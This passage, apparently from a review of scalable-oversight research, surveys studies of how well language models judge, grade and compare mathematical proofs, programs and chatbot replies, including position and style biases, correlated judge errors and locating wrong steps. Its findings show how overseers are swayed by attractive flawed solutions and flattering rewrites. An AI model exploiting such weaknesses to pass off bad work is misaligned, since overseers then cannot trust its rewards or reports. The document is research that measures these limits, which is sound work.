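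Errors in the answer keys could produce a similar pattern. A key is more likely to be wrong when a strong model disagrees with it, and an overseer that correctly accepts the model's solution is then counted as missing a mistake. But this could hardly explain the whole drop. If Qwen2.5-72B really caught 68% of Qwen3-32B's mistakes, the measured rate would fall to 17% only if three quarters of the recorded mistakes were errors in the key. The drop appeared in all three subject areas and for nearly all the judging models. It persisted with a 235-billion-parameter model, with different instructions, and with two models that reason at length before answering. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the direction of the effect is more informative than the exact rates.

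Zhou and colleagues also asked whether models that solve problems better judge them better. Over all problems they do, almost in proportion, but the relationship changes with difficulty:

| Mathematics problems | Solving ability | Balanced accuracy of verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Hard (20–30% of attempts succeed) | Qwen3-32B solves about 60%, Qwen2.5-72B about 40% | About 70% for both |
| Medium (40–50%) | Qwen3-32B solves about 80%, another model about 50% | About 75% and 70% |
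| Easy (over 90%) | Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-7B both solve nearly all | About 10 points apart |

The results on easy problems are the most surprising, because a model that can solve nearly all of them could reject wrong solutions just by comparing answers. Apparently the models often didn't work out their own answer, or abandoned it after reading the solution. Training an overseer to rely more on its own answer might help on easy problems, but on hard ones it would lead to more false rejections.

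Using a better overseer also sometimes makes little difference. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to filter solutions, keeping only those the judge accepted. With strong generators, or with very easy or very hard problems, the two filters did about equally well, and each raised the share of correct solutions by 10 points or less. Filtering helped weaker generators more. On fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering with GPT-4o cut the gap between Google's Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5.

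### Grading proofs

When a problem asks for a proof, there is no short answer to match. Dekoninck and colleagues collected 5,062 proofs that models had written for 1,010 competition problems. Thirteen judges, all of whom had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stages of selection for it, marked each proof correct or incorrect. They accepted 43% of the proofs. The judges had little warning of failure, since only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect proofs included a statement that the model could not solve the problem.

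Models then judged 292 of the proofs. Only 36% of these were correct, so rejecting everything would have scored 64%. GPT-4.1 scored 61%, while GPT-5 scored 89%. Training on the human verdicts raised an 8-billion-parameter model from 71% to 84%, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the test proofs came from the same collection as the training proofs. Three of the four models that judged their own proofs did worse on them than on other models' proofs, apparently because a model tends to miss the same errors when judging a proof as when writing it. For o3, accuracy was 77% on its own proofs and 85% to 88% on those of other models.

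Luong and colleagues report results that look much better for an automatic grader built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which marks proofs from 0 to 7 using a reference solution and grading guidelines. Across 14 models, the grader's average mark for each model over 30 problems had a correlation with the human average of 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. For 170 of the team's own experimental systems, the correlation was 0.87.

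These figures show that the grader can rank models, which is much easier than judging a single proof. If the grader's errors are independent and fall equally in both directions, averaging over 30 problems shrinks them by a factor of √30, or about 5.5. On individual proofs, Luong and colleagues found that the grader sometimes missed high-level logical errors and marked down correct but unconventional solutions. They also had models sort 1,000 proofs into four grades without a reference solution or guidelines. The best, o3, chose the right grade 54% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Training rewards individual solutions, so an overseer that ranks models well may still be a poor source of rewards.

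*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) used the same 1,000 proofs to test whether cheap models can do this work. Three open models each received the problem, a reference proof and a general description of the grades, but not the problem's marking scheme. A proof passed if it earned at least 6 points out of 7. On a sample of 200 proofs, the best cheap judge agreed with the human pass or fail 87.5% of the time, compared with 85.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which cost about a hundred times as much. The sample is too small to show which is better, but it makes a large advantage for the expensive model unlikely.

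Combining the three cheap judges lets a developer choose which mistakes to make. Here *precision* is the share of accepted proofs that are really correct. The published figures for all 1,000 proofs imply the last two columns:

| Rule for accepting a proof | Precision | True-positive rate | True-negative rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least two of three accept | 74.4% | 91.2% | 84% | 87% |
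| All three accept | 85.5% | 77.7% | 93% | 85% |

d′ is about 2.3 under both rules, so requiring unanimity mainly moves the criterion. Grayzel predicted that unanimity would beat the other rules on 600 new proofs. Unanimity tied with them in overall agreement but again had the highest precision.

Human graders had failed about one in seven of the proofs that all three judges accepted. All three judges accepted 6.8% of the failing proofs, about fourteen times the 0.5% expected if their mistakes were independent. Some of these were probably borderline proofs or grading mistakes, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the judges miss many of the same errors. If so, adding more judges of the same kind would make verdicts stricter but would not catch the errors they all miss.

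Judges can also struggle with the work of people less able than they are. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 224 exam answers by high-school students and had models write 224 answers to the same 14 problems while posing as students. Four leading models graded both sets with a reference answer and a step-by-step marking scheme. Google's Gemini 3 Pro matched the expert's mark exactly on 68% of the model-written answers and 38% of the real ones. It was off by two or more points on 13% of the model-written answers and 29% of the real ones. The other three models also graded the students' answers less accurately, though the gap was small for DeepSeek-V3.2, which graded both sets poorly.

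Mao and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliarity. Models' errors fell into tight clusters, while the students' errors were more varied and harder for a language model to predict. Untidy presentation was not the main cause, because when the researchers rewrote 72 badly graded answers in a standard style, 64 still received marks that were off by at least two points. An overseer tested on only one family of generators may therefore do worse on another, even if the new one is no stronger. But the judge was assigning marks, and many of the disagreements were about how severely to punish an error. In 26 of the 64 disagreements that the researchers examined, the judge gave partial credit for steps after a mistake where the marking scheme gave none. Asking only whether a solution is correct would avoid some of these disagreements.

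### The effect of a reference solution

Dekoninck and colleagues found that giving models the official solution had almost no benefit for their verdicts on proofs, even though it removed the need to solve the problem. Accuracy changed by between −2.7 and +4.7 points across eight models, and none of the differences was statistically significant. GPT-5 lost 0.3 points. The largest gain went to the least accurate of the eight, the 8-billion-parameter model before its training on human verdicts.

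The benefit is greater when the judge has to award partial credit. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, separated the effect of a reference solution from that of a marking scheme. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded proofs out of 7 alone, then with the most similar reference solution, then with a marking scheme that it had derived from that solution. The table gives its average error in points:

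| What the grader had | Proofs from 2025 olympiads | Proofs of IMO shortlist problems |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and proof only | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Plus a similar reference solution | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| Plus a marking scheme derived from it | 1.49 | 1.26 |

On the 2025 olympiads, the grader working alone had a larger error than the 1.87 that would have resulted from giving every proof the average mark. Most of the improvement came with the marking scheme. Without either aid, the grader already separated complete proofs from incomplete ones well, but it gave unfinished proofs too many points. A judge can see that a proof has a gap without knowing how much of the work remains, and the marking scheme provides that information.

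Reference solutions may matter more for weak judges than for strong ones. Grayzel cites a study by Naik and colleagues in which cheap models without a reference trailed the best models by about 10% in accuracy. His own cheap judges had a reference and were no less accurate than the best models. The two studies used different models and proofs, so the reference may not explain the whole difference. But that explanation would fit Zhou and colleagues' finding that models reject correct solutions because they get the problem wrong themselves. If the reference does explain it, a reference would help most when the judge cannot solve the problem.

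A reference solution can also mislead an overseer. In *When LLMs Help*, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) found that a model grading university coursework sometimes gave lower marks to students whose approach differed from the instructor's. A strong generator is likely to find approaches that differ from the reference, so an overseer that relies on the reference could penalise it for being original.

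### How often people agree

Human verdicts serve as the standard in all these studies of proofs, so their own reliability limits what the studies can show. In three of the studies, two people graded some of the same work:

| Graders and task | Two people agree | Model and person agree |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad-level judges, correct or incorrect (Dekoninck and colleagues) | 90.4% | 61–89% |
| Expert markers, exact mark on an exam answer (Mao and colleagues) | 82% | 26–38% |
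| Teaching assistants, quality of a solution (Mahinpei and colleagues) | 86.7% | 63–67% |

For comparison, two judges who each accepted 43% of Dekoninck and colleagues' proofs at random would agree 51% of the time. From the 90.4% agreement, the researchers estimate that a single judge errs on about 5% of proofs. This assumes that judges err independently with probability p, and so agree with probability (1 − p)² + p². But errors are unlikely to be independent, because most disagreements arose when one judge overlooked a mistake, and another careful reader may overlook the same mistake. Two judges who both miss it count as agreeing, so the real error rate is probably higher than 5%. The proofs were also for competition problems, 84% of them at high-school level. Proofs in research papers are longer and leave more steps to the reader, so agreement on them could well be lower.

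Mahinpei and colleagues found that teaching assistants disagreed with a model for different reasons than they disagreed with each other. Graduate and undergraduate assistants and a system built on OpenAI's o3-mini independently graded 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question. When two assistants disagreed, one of them had usually missed an error. When the model disagreed with an assistant, it had often found a real error but penalized it more heavily, or had objected to skipped steps that the course allowed. On the last part, which depended on the earlier ones, the assistants agreed with each other 93% of the time and with the model only 33% of the time. Much of the gap between assistants and model in this small study of a single question therefore came from a difference in standards, which clearer instructions might narrow.

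The assistants graded without any help from the model, whereas Dekoninck and colleagues gave their judges some help after the first few hundred proofs. The grading screen began to show a list of possible problems compiled by o4-mini, which was told not to give a verdict. The judges reported that the lists made them faster and better at finding errors. The researchers checked whether the lists swayed the judges by comparing how often the judges agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts before and after the lists were added, and found no significant difference.

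This is some evidence that the judges were not simply deferring to the model. But it does not fit well with their impression that they were finding more errors. If the lists had pointed them to real mistakes that o4-mini detected and they had been missing, their verdicts should have moved closer to o4-mini's. Perhaps the lists mostly saved time, or the improvement was too small to detect. A direct test would have some judges grade the same proofs with the lists and others without them, and then compare both sets of verdicts with a more careful reading.

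## Choosing the better of two solutions

Two graders who disagree about how many marks to deduct for an error can still agree on which of two solutions is better. *Comparative judgment*, a method of assessing students' work, relies on this. Judges see two pieces of work at a time and pick the better one, and a statistical model turns many such choices into a single scale. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) traces the idea to a law that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. Developers of language models use much the same method to train reward models.

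### From choices to scores

In the simplest version of Thurstone's model, each solution has a true quality q, and a judge's impression of it is normally distributed around q. The judge picks the solution that seems better. If both impressions have a standard deviation of 1, the judge picks A over B with probability Φ((q_A − q_B)/√2). This is the signal-detection formula for comparisons, with q_A − q_B in place of d′.

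Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's model, published in 1952, gives each solution a score r and replaces the bell curve with the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)):

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B).

Two solutions with equal scores each win half the time. A solution that scores 1 point higher wins 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher wins 88% of the time. The odds multiply across comparisons, so if A beats B three times for every loss, and B beats C twice for every loss, then A should beat C six times for every loss, even if no judge has compared A with C.

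Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. *OpenDeepThink* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) uses this model to choose among 20 programs that a language model has written for the same problem. Each program is first compared with only four random opponents, so its win rate depends heavily on which opponents it gets. The fitted scores correct for this, because a win over a strong opponent counts for more than a win over a weak one. According to earlier work cited by Xiong and colleagues, the correction hardly matters when judges compare every possible pair.

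A reward model goes one step further. It is a neural network that reads a problem and one solution and outputs the score r. For each pair in the training data, training reduces the loss

−log σ(r_winner − r_loser).

Each update raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by an amount proportional to the probability the network gave to the wrong outcome. That probability is 0.5 if the two scores are equal, 0.12 if the winner already leads by 2, and 0.88 if it trails by 2. Once trained, the network can score a solution on its own, as best-of-N and reinforcement learning require.

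Only the difference between scores appears in the formula, so adding 100 to every score changes none of the predictions. Zhou, Chai and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores, partly to pick one of the many equivalent sets, but this choice is a convention unrelated to correctness. The ambiguity is worse for a reward model because labellers compare solutions to the same problem, so the arbitrary constant can differ from one problem to the next. A score of 3 on one problem and 1 on another doesn't show that the first solution is more likely to be right.

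In the fraction problem, suppose the correct solution, B, beats A 73% of the time. Scores of 1 for B and 0 for A fit this perfectly. If A beats a still worse solution, D, equally often, scores of 1 for A and 0 for D fit just as well, although both solutions are wrong. A tie doesn't show whether the solutions are correct either. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) tells the judge to answer "no preference" if two mathematical solutions are equally good or equally flawed.

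### When both solutions are wrong

This matters most when the generator usually fails. If each solution has an independent 10% chance of being correct, both solutions in a pair are wrong 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), and exactly one is correct 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9).

| Share of solutions that are correct | Both wrong | One correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 18% | 1% |
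| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 1% | 18% | 81% |

With the 10% generator, an overseer that never errs on a mixed pair picks a correct solution 19% of the time, nearly twice the rate of picking at random. In the other 81% of pairs, both solutions are wrong, so a reward model trained on these pairs learns mainly what makes one wrong solution preferable to another.

That lesson can be useful if the preferred solution is closer to being right, as when one has a slip in the last line and the other misreads the problem, but it can also just teach neat presentation. In Yu's lander experiments, the goal was to land on the left half of the pad. When shown one landing on each side, the judge chose correctly 98% of the time, but most early training pairs contained two crashes. The first training attempt ended with every lander crashing, because the written descriptions omitted the speeds that the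 judge needed to tell a near-landing from a violent impact. A developer should therefore test an overseer on the mix of pairs it will face in training.

The 18% in the table is also a best case, because correct solutions cluster on the easier problems. A generator that always solves a tenth of its problems and never solves the others is right 10% of the time but produces no mixed pairs. Zhou, Chai and colleagues found that 11% of the programs Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote for their 64 hardest programming problems passed. If every attempt had an independent 11% chance of passing, 20 attempts would include a success on 90% of the problems, but they did so on only 50%.

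Comparisons then picked a passing program on 23% of these hard problems, which is less than half of the hard problems that had one. On problems of medium difficulty, where 76% of programs passed and every problem had at least one passing program, comparisons picked a passing program 95% of the time. A rare correct program has to beat many wrong ones, and most of the comparisons don't include it.

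One remedy is to add a few solutions that the developer already knows to be right or wrong. These fix the constant, so the developer can draw a line on the scale between right and wrong solutions. But they help only if correct solutions rank above flawed ones, and a well-presented wrong solution may rank above a correct one that is badly written.

Another remedy is to check the final answer first. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (Lin, Zhang and Feng, 2026) takes only solutions whose final answer matches the key and compares each with solutions that the same model wrote after seeing the answer. The comparison tests whether the reasoning is genuine or made up to fit the answer. The paper reports that the contrast is clear enough for a small judge. The method still needs an answer key, which an overseer of the hardest problems won't have.

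### Is comparing easier than scoring?

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had OpenAI's GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of chatbot replies, both by scoring each reply on its own from 0 to 100 and by comparing the two side by side. Reference scores that came with the data determined which reply counted as better. When scoring replies separately, GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so 60% of the pairs tied, compared with 4% when it judged them side by side. Counting a tie as half right, accuracy was 60.5% with separate scores and 80.6% with side-by-side comparison.

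If GPT-5 had been unable to see any difference between the tied replies, forcing it to choose would have produced coin flips and no improvement. But among the tied pairs for which the reference favoured one reply, it chose that reply 78.5% of the time. The published figures also imply that comparing beat scoring on the pairs that the scores had separated:

| Pairs | Accuracy of scores | Accuracy of comparisons |
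|---|---|---|
| Scores tied (about 60%) | 50%, by guessing | 78.5% |
| Scores differed (about 40%) | 75% | About 85% |

About four fifths of the improvement therefore came from breaking ties. The rest came from better judgments on pairs that weren't tied, which is a gain in discernment. It is less clear whether breaking ties is also a gain in discernment, since GPT-5 may have noticed the differences when scoring but rounded both scores to the same number.

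A separate test suggests that rounding is not the whole explanation. Landesberg averaged five scores for each reply on 500 prompts with four replies each. This cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but raised the judge's accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Seeing the replies together therefore probably helps in a way that repeated scoring does not.

Ties also make separate verdicts look worse than they are. Zhou, Chai and colleagues assembled 500 pairs of programs, each with one correct and one incorrect. The judge identified the correct program in 86.2% of pairs when it compared the two, but when it judged each program separately, it was right about both in only 59.2%. It accepted 96.4% of the correct programs but rejected only 62.2% of the incorrect ones, so in most of the remaining pairs it accepted both. If a coin flip settles every tie, where both programs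 got the same verdict, judging separately picks out the correct program about 79% of the time, and the gap shrinks from 27 points to 7.

A comparison gives the judge more evidence than a verdict does, so even those 7 points don't show that the judge is more discerning when it compares. The two verdict rates imply a d′ of about 2.1, at which a judge should choose correctly in 93% of comparisons. The actual rate was 86%, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.5. On this evidence, comparing is a better way to choose between two programs, but the judge gains less from seeing the second program than signal detection theory predicts.

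Yu's lander experiment gave a similar result. When the scores were not tied, they were right on 61% to 63% of pairs, not far below the 65% to 66% for comparisons overall. The more capable of the two judges was slightly better at comparing but slightly worse at scoring, because it gave more than a third of the descriptions a 9 and many of the rest a 0. Scoring requires a judge to use a scale sensibly as well as see differences, and capable models can be bad at using the scale.

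Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, removed the difference in scale by having models rate solutions from 1 to 10 whether they saw one solution at a time or two. When models chose among their own solutions to mathematics and programming problems, rating in pairs led them to a correct solution up to 10 percentage points more often than rating singly. But each solution appeared in several pairs, so it received several ratings. When the researchers equalised total compute, they used the extra calls in the single-rating condition to generate more solutions, not to rate the same ones again. Some of the advantage may therefore come from averaging several ratings of each solution.

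Comparisons can also help weak models match a strong one. Xiong and colleagues asked open models which of two medical licensing questions was harder, and the comparisons predicted real difficulty better than ratings did. The best prediction combined comparisons with the models' own attempts at the questions and some basic features of the text. On one exam, its correlation with true difficulty was 0.447, compared with 0.443 for direct ratings by Anthropic's far more capable Claude Opus 5. Comparisons leave a constant in the difficulty scores undetermined, but that didn't matter here because difficulty is relative.

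The advantage doesn't always survive when there are more than two candidates. Landesberg also had judges choose the best of four replies, either by scoring all four or by comparing all six pairs. The table shows how much of the possible improvement over a random choice each method achieved:

| Judge | Scoring | Comparing all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini (100 prompts) | 26% | 12% |
| GPT-5 (40 prompts) | 80% | 69% |

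Comparing also used more than twice as many tokens. These samples are small, and comparing did better, by 51% to 21%, in a larger but incomplete set of comparisons on 3,741 prompts. The result for pairs doesn't settle which method is better for choosing among many solutions.

### Pairs with one correct solution

Much of this evidence concerns chatbot replies, for which "better" means what people or a stronger model prefer. JudgeBench is a test made of pairs labelled for objective correctness, in mathematics, programming and other subjects. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 models on 350 of its pairs and on MT-Bench, whose labels record human preferences. Here are five of the models:

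| Judge | Agrees with human preference (MT-Bench) | Picks the correct answer (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% |

The five models score almost the same on preferences, but on correctness, where guessing scores 50%, they range from 66% (a sensitivity, d′, of 0.6) to 96% (a d′ of about 2.5). A judge's agreement with people about which reply reads better is therefore poor evidence that it can tell which solution is right. The models date from April 2026 or earlier, and the best of them was already close to a perfect score. Strong judges can therefore compare answers of this difficulty, but this test doesn't show how well they would judge work by a generator stronger than themselves.

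Comparison doesn't rescue a very small judge. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 on the reasoning pairs of another benchmark, RewardBench. Each judge answered either at once or after writing out its reasoning:

| Judge's parameters | Immediate answer | After reasoning | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 51.5% | 70.3% | 4.3 times |
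| 1.7 billion | 65.8% | 86.9% | 2.9 times |
| 4 billion | 77.1% | 96.1% | 2.5 times |

Without reasoning, the smallest model did no better than chance. A reference answer from a stronger model raised the largest judge's accuracy from 77% to 86% but left the smallest at 50%, apparently because the smallest could not use it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning Is Not Free* that reasoning helps judges most in mathematics and programming, where they must check intermediate steps. On safety and knowledge questions, it helped little and sometimes led them to consider irrelevant points.

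### What sways a comparison

A judge's choice between two solutions can depend on which one it sees first. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, presented 1,120 pairs in both orders. Swapping the order changed the verdict on 25% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for a small Qwen3 model and 76% for Llama3-8B. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reports that judges favoured the option shown first by 8.6 points on average, more than the typical difference between the systems being tested.

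Asking the same question again in the same order won't reveal this bias. Norman and colleagues found two judges that almost always repeated their verdicts but heavily favoured one slot, including Qwen3 8B, which chose it about 69% of the time. Other models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had almost no such bias. The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and treat a contradiction as a tie, which doubles the number of queries and brings back some of the ties that comparison was supposed to remove.

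A judge's bias toward style is harder to cancel than its bias toward position, because style stays with the solution when the order changes. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, had a model rewrite the reply that a judge had liked less to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The rewriting reversed about 35% of preferences when four open models compared the two replies directly, and 9% when they scored each reply separately. No one independently checked the quality of the rewritten replies, so some may really have been better.

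The same researchers also built pairs in which both replies followed every formatting instruction, so the correct verdict was a tie. Judges tied 85% to 93% of these pairs when they scored the replies, but only 2% to 7% when they compared them, even though they could declare a tie. Coarse scores hide real differences, as in Landesberg's experiment, but they also hide differences that shouldn't count. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes the same mismatch between formats in two OpenAI models, which gave pairs of replies nearly equal scores and then picked winners that often changed when the researchers repeated the question.

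For training, the worrying case is a flawed solution that looks good. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, tested judges on 319 pairs in which one reply followed the instructions and the other was an attractive failure:

| Judge | Scoring | Comparing | Comparing after separate notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 36% | 54% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 68% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 86% |

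On ordinary pairs from MT-Bench, by contrast, all of these models did better by comparing than by scoring. GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than chance when comparing the adversarial pairs, so it systematically preferred the attractive reply. For GPT-4o, comparing those pairs was only slightly worse than scoring them, which suggests that comparison is riskiest for weak overseers.

The researchers read the judges' explanations for 100 mistaken choices and found that 64 correctly described the flaw in the reply the judge preferred. This finding led to the method in the table's last column, in which the judge writes notes on each reply separately before comparing them. The method helped the weaker judges a great deal on adversarial pairs but made little difference on ordinary ones.

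Language models also tend to favour their own work. Singh and colleagues cite evidence that a model judging its own solutions one at a time accepts too many wrong ones. Comparing two solutions by the same generator should cancel the judge's general liking for that generator's style, since both solutions benefit from it. But comparison can't cancel a false belief that the judge shares with the generator, or the judge's bias towards its own solution when the other is someone else's.

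Adding judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. According to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), leading models from different companies make many of the same mistakes on RewardBench, with a correlation of 0.42 between their errors. Six of them provided about as much evidence as two independent judges. Adding five weaker open models raised this to the equivalent of nearly four, because the weaker models tended to fail on different pairs.

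A judge's choices may not fit any ranking. For example, it may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to one such cycle gives all three solutions the same score, which hides the contradiction. Feng and colleagues attribute such behaviour to judges that apply different criteria to different pairs. Asking a judge to write down its criteria first reduced contradictions between the two orders of showing a pair by 16% and departures from a consistent ranking by 11%.

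Contradictions were much more common when one model had written all the candidate answers, as in best-of-N and reinforcement learning. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best judges in the study, had inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of these difficult cases. But the questions were mostly open-ended, and two answers by the same model are often about equally good, so a reversal does not necessarily mean the judge missed an error.

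### People as judges

People are not obviously more consistent. When Feng and colleagues applied the same test to human judges, about a third of the verdicts on complex tasks changed when the two answers were shown in the opposite order. Judges compared every pair in a set of six answers in both orders, making 30 judgments per set. On average, at least 6.5 of these would have had to change to fit any consistent ranking.

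People are also slow at comparing answers. Twenty graduate-level researchers took 7.3 minutes per comparison when the answers came from models of very different ability, and 10.4 minutes when they all came from one capable model. At the slower rate, one person would need about two and a half hours to compare all 15 pairs among six answers. Comparing only some pairs takes far less time, but the ranking then depends more on the Bradley-Terry model's assumption that a single score per answer can explain every choice.

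## Finding the first wrong step

Identifying which line of a solution is wrong provides more information for training than rejecting the whole solution or preferring another one. But it is also much harder to do correctly, and experts often disagree about where the error is.

### What counts as a wrong step

In solution A, line 5 contains the mistake and line 6 follows correctly from line 5. Zheng and colleagues ask only for the first mistake, so they don't have to decide whether line 6 is wrong. Pandit and colleagues ask for a label on every step, and their annotators mark as wrong any step that builds on a mistake, which makes both line 5 and line 6 wrong.

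Step labels are therefore not independent. An overseer that catches the error in line 5 will usually reject line 6 as well, and one that misses it will usually accept both lines. Pandit and colleagues' 200 solutions contain 780 wrong steps, and their published rates imply that 158 of the solutions are flawed. That is an average of about five wrong steps per flawed solution, so finding or missing a single mistake can change about five labels.

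Omissions are hard to locate under either rule, because when a proof omits a case, no line contains the mistake. Pandit and colleagues tell annotators to mark the step that states the incomplete result, or the last step if the proof as a whole missed the case. Another team could reasonably mark the line where the solver first listed the cases. So two experts can agree completely about the mathematics and still mark different steps.

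### How small error rates add up

Checking step by step gives an overseer many chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 5% of sound steps and its errors are independent, it clears a sound ten-step solution with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To clear 90% of such solutions, it could flag no more than about 1% of sound steps.

| Sound steps wrongly flagged | 5-step solutions cleared | 10-step | 20-step |
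|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

False alarms also make real errors harder to locate. To locate a mistake at step 5, the overseer must first accept the four correct steps before it. If it wrongly flags 5% of correct steps and catches 80% of wrong ones, it identifies step 5 as the first error 65% of the time (0.95⁴ × 0.8).

Real judges do better than this because their false alarms tend to fall in the same solutions. GPT-5 flagged 5.7% of the sound steps in Pandit and colleagues' collection, where the average solution has 9.3 steps. If its errors had been independent, it would have cleared about 58% of the correct solutions, but it cleared 86%. The labelling rule probably explains part of the difference. A judge that wrongly flags one step must also flag the sound steps that build on it, so a few solutions can account for many of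 its wrong labels.

### Finding a mistake and fixing it

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested models on mistakes that take no special expertise to recognise. They collected 2,186 solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle: sorting words, tracking shuffled objects, logical deduction, arithmetic and closing nested brackets. Non-expert annotators labelled four of the five kinds and agreed almost perfectly.

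All five models did poorly. GPT-4, the best of them, answered correctly for 40% of the solutions when it read each one whole and named a step, and for 53% when it judged one step at a time. Asking it to reason before judging each step raised its accuracy on shuffled objects from 65% to 91% but cut its accuracy on logical deduction from 68% to 10%. Models reported mistakes in correct solutions more often when the format required more text. Tyen and colleagues suggest the same explanation as above, that each extra call is another chance of a false alarm.

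They then told PaLM 2 where its first mistake was. PaLM 2 rewrote that step, with some randomness, until it produced a different one, and then finished the solution. Depending on the task, this corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, compared with 5% to 22% when PaLM 2 restarted from a random step. The rewriting also made up to 11% of the right answers wrong. In simulations, locations that were right about 60% to 70% of the time were accurate enough for the method to correct more answers than it made wrong on most tasks.

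"Correcting" here means retrying from the step where the error occurred. PaLM 2 could do this without understanding its mistake, as long as it didn't repeat it. An error location can therefore help a generator even when the overseer can't explain what went wrong.

Models that reason at length have since become much better at finding these mistakes. On the same benchmark, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, report accuracies of 17% to 62% for GPT-4, depending on the task, and 64% to 92% for OpenAI's o3. The GPT-4 figures match Tyen and colleagues' results for reading the solution whole, which was usually not GPT-4's best format:

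| Task | GPT-4, reading the whole solution | GPT-4, best of three formats | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets | 17% | 44% | 89% |
| Sorting words | 35% | 44% | 64% |
| Logical deduction | 41% | 68% | 83% |
| Arithmetic | 44% | 44% | 91% |
| Shuffled objects | 62% | 91% | 92% |

o3 is still ahead on every task, but on shuffled objects a better prompt would have closed nearly the whole gap. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B give a cleaner comparison, because only one of them reasons at length. That version scored 51% on sorting words, compared with 3% for the other, and led by about 20 points on brackets and logical deduction. On arithmetic and shuffled objects, the two were almost level.

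These puzzles are easy for o3, and PaLM 2 is a much weaker model. The retest shows that a strong judge can find a weak generator's mistakes, but scalable oversight is meant for cases where the judge is weaker than the generator.

### When experts disagree about the step

Finding the first mistake is harder in mathematics, for people as well as models. Zheng and colleagues gathered 3,400 solutions by twelve open models and hired annotators with doctoral-level mathematics to mark the first mistake in each. Three annotators judged each solution and could consult a reference solution. If they disagreed, up to two more judged it, and the researchers kept the solution once three agreed.

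| Problems | First three agree, flawed solutions | First three agree, correct solutions | Right answers with a flawed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade school | 67% | 96% | 3.5% |
| Competition | 59% | 92% | 19% |
| Olympiad | 53% | 85% | 32% |
| Olympiad, hardest set | 48% | 80% | 52% |

These figures overstate the agreement because they exclude about 30% of the solutions, mostly ones where no three of five annotators gave the same reply. With those included, the first three annotators agreed on only about 46% of solutions. Some disagreement is natural when there are nine or ten possible replies instead of two. But the annotators also reported hesitating whenever they were unsure how to solve the problem, even though they only had to check a solution. An overseer that can't solve a problem may therefore also struggle to locate errors in solutions to it.

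The last column counts solutions like C. On the hardest problems, just over half of the sampled solutions with right answers had at least one flawed step.

Zheng and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1-mini had a balanced F1 of 88%, compared with 62% for GPT-4o. All the process reward models they tested scored lower than GPT-4o. The solutions that most divided the experts had already been removed, so the remaining ones were probably easier than a fresh sample would be.

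### Three questions about the same solutions

Pandit and colleagues tested whether such scores would hold up against stronger generators. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write proofs for 80 problems from ten recent olympiads. Fifty-two annotators, most with graduate degrees, labelled the 1,860 steps of 200 solutions, and each solution went through three rounds of review. The work took more than 500 hours. Annotators approved 58% of the steps but only 42 of the 200 solutions. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only four of its 72 solutions were fully correct.

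Llama-3.3-70B, which had a balanced F1 of 58% on Zheng and colleagues' solutions, scored 2.5% on these. The collection also allows a direct comparison of three kinds of judgment on identical material. These are balanced accuracies:

| Judge | Each step | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5% | 89.7% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4% | 85.7% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 78.2% | 53.5% |
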